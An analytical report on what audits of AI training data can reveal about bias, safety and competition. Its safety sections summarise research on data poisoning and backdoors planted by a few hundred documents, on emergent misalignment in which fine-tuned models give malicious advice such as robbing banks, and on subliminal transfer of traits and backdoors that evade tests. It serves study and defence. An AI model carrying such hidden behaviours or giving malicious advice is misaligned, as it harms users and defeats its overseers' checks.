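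The 42 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to read some of the C4 documents that the same classifier had labelled as African American English. The readers found features of the dialect in 45 percent of the documents that the classifier rated 50 to 60 percent likely to be in it, but in only 23 percent of those it rated at least 90 percent likely. Many of the others were lists of search terms or of rappers' names. The filter's effect is probably still real, because Deas and colleagues also used a separate tool to look for 17 grammatical features of the dialect, and all 17 were less common after filtering.

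Newer filters have similar effects. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans. African American English made up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of each general-purpose dataset they examined.

The text in the dialect was also of poor quality. In 51 percent of the C4 documents where the readers found the dialect, they thought the writer probably wasn't a native speaker. Some of these documents were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. Adding more such text would bring the dialect's share of the data closer to its speakers' share of the population, but the model would represent those speakers worse. The readers also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed with each other no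 more often than chance. An auditor who reports such a figure should also report the disagreement.

Language models could label far more documents for bias than people can, but *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that they were persistently better at detecting bias against some groups than others, and consistently weak when a text targeted people who belong to more than one group. An auditor who relies on automatic labels should have people check a sample for each group.

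Even an honest description of a dataset can mislead. Researchers assembled the BabyLM corpus to resemble the language that children encounter. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compared it with a reconstruction of the data behind BERT, an older Google model trained on books and Wikipedia. The BabyLM corpus had a higher rate of toxic and hateful sentences, some containing blatantly racist terms. A public summary that called it "child-directed language" would have reassured readers who needed a warning, but a modest random sample would probably have exposed the problem.

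### Why the developer chose the data

A list of a dataset's contents also leaves out the decisions behind them. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that people can't contest a dataset if they know what it includes but not why. For example, outsiders don't know how Anthropic, Google and OpenAI decide which pages their crawlers collect first. Earlier research found that such decisions can favour older, well-linked sites of English-language institutions. Orr adds that developers improvise when building datasets, then write documentation that makes the process look orderly.

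The word filter in C4 supports his argument. "We removed offensive language" sounds harmless, but disclosing that the filter removed every document containing a word from a list made for search suggestions would have prompted somebody to ask what else it removed.

A stated reason also gives an auditor something to test. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) explains that a Dutch training dataset leaves out sources such as Reddit and Common Crawl because they may be rich in discriminatory or offensive opinions. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared English-language models trained with and without Reddit. Without it, scores for gender bias moved closer to neutral on two tests, but scores for racial bias improved on one test and worsened on the other. The Dutch team's reasoning may therefore be only partly right, and nobody could have checked it if the team had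 published only a list of sources.

Orr acknowledges that his proposal has a weakness because a developer can invent a respectable reason for a decision after making it. Records from the time of the decision, such as the results of filtering experiments, would be harder to alter. They would also show how the developer selects its data, so they suit a confidential audit better than a public summary.

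### What AI vendors told public bodies

Developers have reasons to leave even basic documentation vague. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines a form that American state and local governments use when they buy AI systems. The GovAI Coalition, which has more than 600 public bodies as members, uses the form to ask vendors 23 open questions on topics such as training data, performance and intended use. Two of the researchers scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale, and the team interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

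On training data, 22 of the 39 forms got the lowest score, which meant they contained little or no relevant information. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Ten forms got the middle score, typically because the vendor named a type of data, such as government web pages, but didn't explain whom the data represented or how it had obtained the data. Vendors did better at explaining what their products were for, perhaps because that also helps to sell them.

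In the interviews, vendors said they feared that rivals would obtain their answers through public-records requests. Some had built their products on another company's model and didn't know what was in its training data.

Because the forms were voluntary and many were public, a compulsory and confidential form might produce better answers. But some vendors couldn't have answered under any rules. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating the forms as the start of a conversation and combining them with independent audits and tests.

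### Could an auditor just test the model?

An auditor can look for bias by testing the chatbot directly, which may seem to make the work on data unnecessary. The health service could write the same medical question in two dialects and compare the answers. Patients see only the chatbot's answers, and Shen and colleagues concede that a representative dataset is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for an unbiased model. A developer can compensate for scarce data by giving it more weight during training, and can also introduce bias into a model trained on balanced data.

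Experiments by Yahia and colleagues provide good evidence for this view. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one stereotyped word, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and recorded how often a model gave the stereotyped version a higher probability. A neutral model would do so half the time. They tested 25 models that differed only in their training data and found broadly similar patterns of bias.

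The differences that did appear were hard to predict. On one test, a model trained on the Dolma dataset favoured the stereotype 61.0 percent of the time, and a model trained on the DCLM dataset did so 61.9 percent of the time. A model trained on a blend of one quarter Dolma and three quarters DCLM scored 63.5 percent, higher than either. An auditor who had read both datasets in full would probably not have predicted this. Chance also matters, since ten models trained on identical data with different random starting points varied by up to 19 percentage points on stereotypes about physical appearance.

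However, the similar patterns may only mean that large web datasets contain similar stereotypes. Yahia and colleagues also counted how often the words in each pair appeared together in the training data. The models tended to favour the stereotype more strongly where the data did, and this relationship emerged early in training. In one model, most of the bias developed within the first 7 percent of pre-training, and later stages changed it little. If that is typical, a developer that waits to test the finished model will discover the bias after the best time to prevent it. But the models studied were much smaller than today's leading ones, which also go through far more fine-tuning.

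The link between data and bias is clearer for images. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the apparent gender of about 200 million people in a public dataset of captioned pictures. For more than 2,000 words such as "sailor", they calculated the share of women among the people pictured, then measured how strongly models associated the word with women. In a linear fit, the share of women accounted for roughly 60 to 70 percent of the variation in gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion, two well-known types of image model. This correlation doesn't prove that the pictures caused the bias, but a developer can use it to decide where to look. The same method gave no clear result for race, because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who weren't white.

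To trace a particular bias to its source, an auditor needs to search the whole dataset, not just a random sample. Girrbach and colleagues included words that appeared as few as 100 times among some 400 million captions, and a random sample of 18,800 captions would almost certainly miss a word that rare.

Knowing the source matters because different causes need different remedies. Suppose the chatbot misunderstands patients who write in African American English. The developer may have collected too little text in the dialect, a filter may have removed it, or advertisers may have written much of what remained. The test results could look the same in all three cases. More data would help in the first case, but in the second the filter might remove the new data too, and in the third the developer needs to remove text before adding any.

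To check for equal treatment, the auditor should start by testing the model and turn to the data if the tests reveal a difference. But buyers can't assume that anyone has run these tests. In Kuehnert and colleagues' study, 21 of the 39 forms contained no performance results.

### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the data used to train and test high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so passing a fairness test is not enough to comply. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The system's supplier must also look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent or reduce them.

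The article makes representativeness easier to judge by tying it to the people the company intends to use the system on. For example, an auditor of recruitment software for Portuguese hospitals can compare the software's data with the people who apply for jobs there. A general-purpose model has no such population, so it is unclear what its data should represent.

To make the comparison, the company needs to know which applicants belong to which group, but European privacy law restricts the use of data such as ethnicity and health. The AI Act as passed in 2024 therefore included an exception allowing suppliers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, moved the exception from Article 10 to a separate article, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's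 *Article 4a*.

The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By that month, only one of the technical standards meant to explain the rules had come out, and it covers quality management. Companies therefore have no official guidance yet on how large a sample to check or what margin of error is acceptable.

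Article 10 doesn't require companies to publish their data, but Article 74 of the act as passed in 2024 lets national authorities get full access to the datasets a supplier used to develop a high-risk system. Many suppliers, however, build on someone else's general-purpose model, including some of the vendors in Kuehnert and colleagues' study. They can hand over their own fine-tuning data, but they don't have the pre-training data, where Yahia and colleagues found that most of the bias begins.

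## What an audit for safety needs to see

A safety auditor wants to know whether a model might cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a weapon or by giving its users malicious advice. The data responsible may be a few hundred documents out of a billion, so even a small error can hide the whole problem. An auditor measuring how much of a dialect a dataset contains can accept an error of that size.

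### 250 documents in a billion

Anyone can put text on the web, and crawlers will copy some of it into training sets. Planting text to change how a model behaves is called data poisoning. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which for a large model is an unrealistic amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data.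 These documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish in response to a trigger, a behavior that is harmless and easy to measure.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The European template's threshold for naming a public dataset is 3 percent, nearly 19,000 times as high.

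Souly and colleagues didn't show that 250 documents could make a leading commercial model do something dangerous. Their models were small by current standards, and producing gibberish is simpler than most harmful behaviour. They also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that developers add later, and in a related experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened it. But in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a more dangerous hidden behaviour could survive ordinary later training on clean data, and that capability tests didn't reveal it.

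Suppose, then, that 250 planted documents are hidden among a billion, so that their share q is 0.00000025. The chance that n randomly drawn documents include none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−qn). An auditor who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one has to bring that down to 5 percent:

> e^(−qn) = 0.05
>
> n = ln(20) / q ≈ 3 / 0.00000025 = 12,000,000

Twelve million documents are only 1.2 percent of the dataset, but one person working full time would need about a century to read them at a minute each. A sample of 18,800 documents, which was enough to measure a dialect, would have less than a 0.5 percent chance of including a planted one. The auditor might also mistake a single planted document for ordinary web junk. A 95 percent chance of seeing two requires a sample of about 19 million.

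Software can scan text faster than people can, so an auditor who has suitable software has little reason to stop at 1.2 percent. Full access, in the form of an unrestricted search, is therefore the lowest level of disclosure that could reveal the planted documents. A membership query would help only someone who already had the planted text.

Even full access may not be enough, because the auditor has to know what to search for. In a trial described in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most automatic screening set-ups found none of the 100 examples planted among 5,040 harmless ones.

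### Known images in LAION-5B

A search works much better when the searcher already has a list of what to look for. LAION-5B is a public index of about five billion online images and their captions. Developers used it to train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. David Thiel, who led the study, said in an interview with Tech Policy Press that it began in 2023, when an outsider told the observatory, a research group, that the index seemed to contain illegal material and that nobody would act on it.

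Child-protection organisations and technology companies keep databases of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known abuse images. For the study *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel's team submitted image addresses from the index to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with such a database. The team also used classifiers and looked for images that closely resembled others. Both methods can find images that are missing from the databases.

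404 Media reported that the team found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The suspected images made up about one in every 1.5 million. By the same arithmetic as before, an auditor would have needed to draw about 4.6 million images at random for a 95 percent chance of including a suspected one.

A description of the dataset would not have helped much, since "captioned images from the web" was accurate. Tests of the image generators hadn't settled the matter either. Anti-abuse researchers knew some models could produce such pictures, but Fortune (2023) reports that they had thought the models did so only by combining adult pornography with innocent photographs of children.

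The investigation needed a search of the full index. A developer with a private collection could let a child-protection organisation do part of this work through membership queries, which would check a list of hashes against the developer's files. That would catch copies of known images, but finding new ones would still require full access.

LAION, the organisation behind the index, took it offline and later released a version with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). Outsiders could investigate because the index was public, but they could not have noticed the same images in a company's private collection.

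### Test questions in the training data

Auditors also have a ready-made list to search for when they check whether the training data contains questions from a test, a problem called contamination. A contaminated test may measure what the model remembers instead of what it can do.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, showed that such checks are feasible at very large scale. They built a search index for 46 terabytes of web text in the equivalent of 50 days on one large server. The index is less than half the size of the text, and most searches take seconds. They then searched it for items from 24 well-known tests. They broke each question or reading passage into overlapping strings of 50 characters and counted the item as contaminated if at least 80 percent of its strings appeared somewhere in the text.

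| Test | Subject | The Pile (text to 2020) | DCLM (text to 2022) | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |

DCLM is more contaminated than the single 2025 crawl, probably because it is larger and selects good pages from a decade of crawls. In 83 percent of its contaminated items, the correct answer appeared alongside the question in the same form as in the test. AIME has only 30 questions, so its figure is less alarming than it looks.

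These tests measure ability, but the same thing can happen to safety tests, where the direction of the error matters. A model that has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous biology will seem to know more than it does, so the auditor errs on the side of caution. But a model that has memorised refusals to a public list of harmful requests will seem safer than it is, and might comply when somebody words the request differently. *HARC* (2026), which presents a method for training models to refuse, reports that its test prompts didn't appear in the training data, though one training set covered the same topics.

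A membership query is enough for this check, but an auditor who sends secret test questions to a developer reveals them, and the developer could train the next model on them. The search by Xu and colleagues also finds only exact matches, so finding none doesn't prove that the test is uncontaminated.

### Narrow fine-tuning data with broad effects

Nobody needs an expert to recognise a test question. Fine-tuning data can do harm that even an attentive reader wouldn't predict.

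In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the controls, in which fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the user had requested it for educational purposes.

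*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results at OpenAI from training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice, which readers are more likely to overlook, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

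The amount of bad data needed to cause misalignment seems to depend on what it is mixed with. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the proportion of bad ones. Misalignment appeared by the time 25 percent of the health advice was wrong, but for code it took 75 percent. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a smaller open model on bad career advice alone. A random 5 percent of their 5,900 examples, about 300, was enough for the full effect, but 1 percent was not. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, 300 bad examples among 5,700 good ones left the misalignment score at zero.

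This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and subjects, but it suggests that good examples can dilute bad ones in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that extra clean data did little to dilute a backdoor. If good examples do dilute bad ones, accidental misalignment of this kind requires a large share of bad examples, which an auditor can find with a small sample. If 25 percent of the examples are bad, a random sample of 11 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

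Sample access is therefore the lowest level that would reveal the problem, provided the auditor gets a separate sample from each fine-tuning dataset, covering every subject in it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment worse.

A description such as "programming examples" would be too vague to reveal a safety problem. Even "programming examples with security flaws" would be ambiguous, because the effect on the model depends on whether the user in the example asked for the flaws. The auditor therefore has to see each request together with its answer, and may need a doctor's help to spot a subtly wrong dose in medical advice. Software can do some of the checking. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, an existing classifier for harmful content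 separated the two almost perfectly.

Predicting the damage is harder. Paulo and colleagues estimated how much each bad example contributed to the misalignment, and the most influential examples differed between models. Removing the worst fifth reduced the share of misaligned answers only from 45 to 40 percent. An auditor who finds a lot of bad advice should probably ask the developer to remove all of it instead of trying to work out which part matters.

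The effect appears in models of many families and sizes, but its cause is still disputed, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, including villains, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the villainous ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activated the relevant parts of a model, and found recurring stories about villainous characters and domination. This supports the explanation but gives an auditor of pre-training data little to act on, because hardly anyone would want to remove every story about villains from the data.

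### Traits that pass through harmless text

An auditor could read every word of the training data and find nothing wrong, even though the data passes on a trait through subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, told a teacher model to have a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write lists of numbers. When they fine-tuned a student model on the lists, it came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned owls.

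*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) notes that the original researchers transmitted misalignment this way, as well as a preference for owls. Its own experiment used ordinary sentences paraphrased by a teacher that preferred dolphins. Students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the sentences were about something else, and by 18 points when the sentences contradicted the preference. Checking the content of training data therefore offers little protection.

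The effect is strongest when the teacher and the student start as copies of the same model, and at first it seemed to require this. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested many other pairings of small models, counting a run as a transfer if the student preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student (number lists) | Runs with a transfer | Median increase in those runs |
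|---|---|---|
| Copies of the same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Far more of the runs in the last row beat every control than chance can explain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the phenomenon to a popular shortcut, fine-tuning a small add-on instead of the whole model. But Tang and colleagues also observed it when fine-tuning the whole model, so the shortcut can't be the full explanation.

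The signal leaves some trace in the data. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number, and in Pythia models these lists reproduced 40 to 92 percent of the effect. An auditor might notice the unusual frequencies but could not tell that they conveyed a preference for owls. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing prevention methods require the developer to know the trait beforehand.

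Dataset information is the lowest level of disclosure that would expose the problem. An auditor who knows the name of the source model can test that model for bad traits, whereas full access to the numbers would be nearly useless without the name. The European template already requires developers to name the source models that are on the market, so for this safety problem a public summary can be more useful than the files.

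The name of the source model may not be enough, however. Developers train models on the output of earlier models, which were themselves trained on the output of others. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that once a trait had reached the first student, it faded only slowly over later generations. The auditor therefore needs the whole ancestry of the synthetic data. Testing the source model can also mislead. Tang and colleagues compared teachers with about equally strong preferences and found that some passed them on much more effectively than others, depending on how their own training documents expressed the preference. They conclude that predicting what a teacher will pass on requires examining its training data too.

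### Leaving dangerous biology out

Most leading developers filter their pre-training data for safety to some extent, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). If a model is never trained on text about a dangerous subject, a malicious user has less to extract from it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers, from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. It removed 8.42 percent of the pre-training documents, which must have included a lot of harmless science. A classifier later cleared nearly half of the documents the list had flagged in the data for the last phase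 of training.

Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the dangerous subjects and didn't reduce their performance on everything else. It took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added only after training. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering doesn't protect a model that can search the web.

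There was enough dangerous material here to remove millions of documents, but it was scattered across the web, so a list of large datasets would not have shown it. To judge a filter, an auditor needs at least detailed dataset information: what the developer tried to remove, by what rule, and how much it removed. Developers rarely provide all of this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) criticizes reports on new models for often omitting the amount of data filtered, which makes comparisons difficult. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions automated filtering of sexual content and personal data but gives no amounts, and promises "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" in future.

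Some developers of biological models have been more specific. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes all animals and plants. The makers of ESM3-open, which models proteins, left out a large set of viral proteins. The model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly worse at predicting them in other proteins. An outsider can test statements this precise on the finished model.

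To confirm directly that nothing dangerous remains, an auditor would have to run a classifier over the full dataset. Even that check would be imperfect, because dangerous passages often occur inside otherwise harmless documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for specific behaviours, so an auditor who finds a good virology filter learns little about whether the model will deceive its users.

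### Could tests of the model replace the data audit?

A developer could argue, with good evidence, that auditors should examine the model rather than its training data, because the harm comes from the model. O'Brien and colleagues measured their models' knowledge of dangerous biology by testing them with questions. Wang and colleagues detected emergent misalignment with 44 questions and almost eliminated it by fine-tuning the model on 120 examples of secure code. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also argues that models can develop unsafe behaviour from safe data, so a clean dataset does not guarantee a safe model.

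Inspecting a model's internals can be an even more sensitive test. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, some of which people can interpret. One feature responded to the speech of morally questionable characters, and its activity distinguished every misaligned model in their main experiments from every aligned one. That activity had already risen substantially when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad and the model's answers still looked normal. A person reading 20 random examples from that dataset would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no bad ones.

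Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could provoke it reliably, and could compare the model just before and just after a short round of fine-tuning. An auditor who suspects a backdoor has none of these advantages, because the model behaves normally until somebody supplies the trigger. Souly and colleagues warn that typical tests can miss backdoors for this reason.

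Some questions are also about the training data itself. Testing an image generator can't establish whether its developer copied illegal photographs, and a high test score alone can't establish whether the test questions were in the training data.

Auditors should start with the model when checking for dangerous knowledge and general misbehaviour, as they should in an audit for bias. They need the training data mainly to check for backdoors, illegal content and contamination. Whenever a developer trains on synthetic text, auditors also need the names of the models that generated it.

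A search for backdoors will often fail too, because the auditor doesn't know what the attacker planted. But as Souly and colleagues point out, an attacker has to choose the planted text before training, while a defender can go back to the data at any time afterwards. If a user reports a strange response two years after a model's release, an auditor can search for the phrase that caused it, find the source, and check which other models trained on that source. The LAION-5B investigation began with a tip of this kind. A similar investigation of a private dataset would work only if the developer had kept the data and a record of which models used it. A law could therefore usefully require both, even if nobody inspects the data when the model is released.

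## What disclosure gives to competitors and to attackers

If a developer publishes the details an auditor needs, its competitors and anyone who wants to sabotage its next model can read them too. Developers mostly stress the risk from competitors. *Copyright, Compliance, and Confidentiality* (Bonadio, Alonso and Tayal, 2025) reports the industry's warning that too much detail would give rivals "the keys to the kingdom".

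The competitive argument against disclosure has four premises. A developer's choices about data strongly affect how well its model performs. Rivals don't know those choices. Rivals could copy the choices if they knew them. A developer that expects to be copied will invest less in finding good data, so models will improve more slowly. The evidence for the first premise is good, but whether the other three hold depends on which details the developer would have to publish.

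### What a data mixture is worth

In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) measured how much the data mixture matters. Most of the team works at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes the data behind its Olmo models. They trained models with one billion parameters on text from 64 groups of data. Compared with taking text from each group in proportion to its size, a tuned mixture made the model about 12 percent better at predicting correct answers, though this doesn't mean that it got 12 percent more questions right. The tuned mixture also matched the proportional mixture's final performance in about a third of the training steps.

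This supports the first premise, but the comparison is with an untuned mixture. A serious competitor already tunes its own, so it would gain only the copied mixture's advantage over its own.

Finding a good mixture also takes fairly little computing power. Chen and colleagues train many tiny models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts performance from the proportions, and choose the mixture with the best prediction. Models with 15 million parameters ranked mixtures much as billion-parameter models did, although models with one million were less reliable. The method takes about three trial runs for each group of data, or 195 for 64 groups. By a rough calculation, those 195 runs need about a ten-thousandth of the computing power that Ai2 used to pre-train its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. However, leading commercial models are much larger, and a company that has refined its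 mixture over several full-size training runs may have learned things that small trials don't reveal.

A copied mixture might not suit the rival's data either. Repeating a small collection too often makes a model worse, so the best proportions depend on how much of each kind of text a developer has. When Chen and colleagues took this limit into account, the best mixture changed significantly.

Even so, an existing mixture is a useful starting point. When Ai2 added or revised datasets, it could keep the old proportions for the unchanged ones and recalculate only the rest. This preserved 95 percent of the improvement with 74 percent fewer trial runs. A rival with very similar data might avoid a comparable share of trial runs by starting from a published mixture. But frequent revisions also make any one mixture outdated, which supports protecting the exact figures for only a short time.

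### Which other details a rival could copy

The name of a data source helps a rival only if the rival didn't already know about the source and can obtain it. Rivals already know about Common Crawl, and they can't obtain an archive that another developer has licensed exclusively. Shen and colleagues note that such deals are starting to appear. Disclosure would help rivals if it revealed a useful public site they had overlooked, such as the free legal site given as an example in xAI's court filing. Most names on a typical developer's list probably wouldn't help a rival.

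A long list of crawled domains contains more obscure sites than a list of datasets does. But a rival with its own large crawl already has many of the pages, so it would mainly learn which smaller sites the developer considered worth keeping.

Filtering rules may be easier to copy than a data mixture, because a rival can run someone else's filter on its own pages. Filters can also change a model substantially, as O'Brien and colleagues showed by filtering out text about dangerous biology. An unusually good in-house filter would therefore be well worth copying.

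Disclosing the names of data vendors would let rivals approach the same vendors. Disclosing prices would be more damaging, since rivals would learn how much to bid and the next publisher would learn how much to demand. But companies also keep quiet about deals that the press has widely reported. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure and found that only IBM disclosed the sources of its licensed data.

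The examples and tasks that developers use in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, often called post-training data, are probably the most valuable thing to copy. A rival could train on them the day they were disclosed. Ai2's results suggest how much this stage can matter. Its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 chat model scored 0.9 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Its Olmo 3.1 model of the same size, which learned to reason step by step before answering, scored 78.1 percent. The newer model's pre-training was also different, so post-training can't account for the whole improvement.

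A description of post-training data, such as "mathematics problems with worked solutions", would not help a rival much. Shen and colleagues point out that outsiders know little about the data that made DeepSeek's R1 model so good at mathematics and coding. Competitors would learn something from a general description of that data, but they would still have to produce the data.

### Developers that publish everything

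A few developers have published all their training data, so their models are a test of what happens without secrecy. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data for every stage of training, along with the code and intermediate versions of the model. The table gives some of their test results, in percent. The first three models in the table have public training data. Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is free to download, but its training data is secret.

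| Test | Olmo 3.1 (32 billion parameters) | K2-V2 (70 billion) | Apertus (70 billion) | Qwen 3 (32 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 70.3 | 0.1 | 70.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 78.4 | 9.7 | 90.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 88.4 | 70.2 | 88.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 64.0 | 27.9 | 67.3 |

Olmo comes close to Qwen, although Ai2 trained it on about a sixth as much text. Training it took about $2.75 million of computing at market prices, not counting the earlier experiments. Apertus does much worse, but openness can't be the reason, since the other two open models do well. Apertus is an ordinary chat model, and Ai2's earlier chat model did almost as badly at competition mathematics.

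Smaller open models show a similar pattern. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, compares a new model with 2.7 billion parameters to SmolLM3, a slightly larger open model from Hugging Face. Ai2's model scored 56.5 and SmolLM3 scored 56.7 on the same tests, but Ai2's model had trained on less than half as much text.

At these sizes, a capable team using data that anyone can download can nearly match a secretive company. Secrecy therefore protects less than the industry assumes, at least against competitors of this quality. The results don't show this for the strongest commercial models, which no fully open project has matched.

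The open projects also confirm that developers copy useful data when they can. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), Ai2 built the pre-training data for Olmo 2 from collections that others had largely assembled. Most of the models' web pages came from DCLM, whose makers had used a classifier to select the best tenth of a cleaned web crawl. But Ai2 copied the files themselves, and if it had only had a summary that named and described DCLM, it would have had to do the crawling and selecting itself.

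It is much harder to tell whether copying reduces investment. Data work can be expensive. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million, of which $4 million went on processing data. A company that had to publish a dataset after spending that much on it would have reason to spend less next time. Ai2 is a poor test of this because it doesn't need to make a profit. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports that the institute won $152 million from Nvidia and the U.S. National Science Foundation for its open work.

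IBM is a better test because it is a business and scored 100 percent on every data question in the index. It sells mainly to other companies, which may value knowing where a model's data came from. But IBM isn't trying to build the world's most capable model, so it may have less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI or Google.

Disclosure could also increase competition. Shen and colleagues argue that it could help new companies enter the market, and Open Future makes the same point about start-ups looking for data to license. A disclosure that hurts a leading developer does not necessarily hurt the public, so a regulator should ask how much investment it would discourage, not just whether it would help a rival. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on investment. The European summaries could provide evidence, but most are too vague to have helped competitors much.

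### Fear of lawsuits

Developers also have reason to keep training data secret because disclosure could give evidence to people who might sue them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had taken from pirate websites, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports a payment of about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books.

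An earlier ruling in the case had found that training a chatbot on copyrighted books wasn't illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them. The source of the files was therefore what cost Anthropic money. Knowing that source would have been of little use to a competitor, who could find the same pirate sites without help, but it was very useful to the authors.

Shen and colleagues argue that obeying California's disclosure law can increase the risk of such lawsuits, so a developer may rationally choose not to comply. A private person who sues over a missing summary can't collect civil penalties, and the state can collect at most $2,500 per violation. If an honest list of sources raised a developer's chance of a $1.5 billion settlement by five percentage points, the expected cost would be $75 million. Unless California counted a missing summary as tens of thousands of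 violations, the developer would save money by not publishing one.

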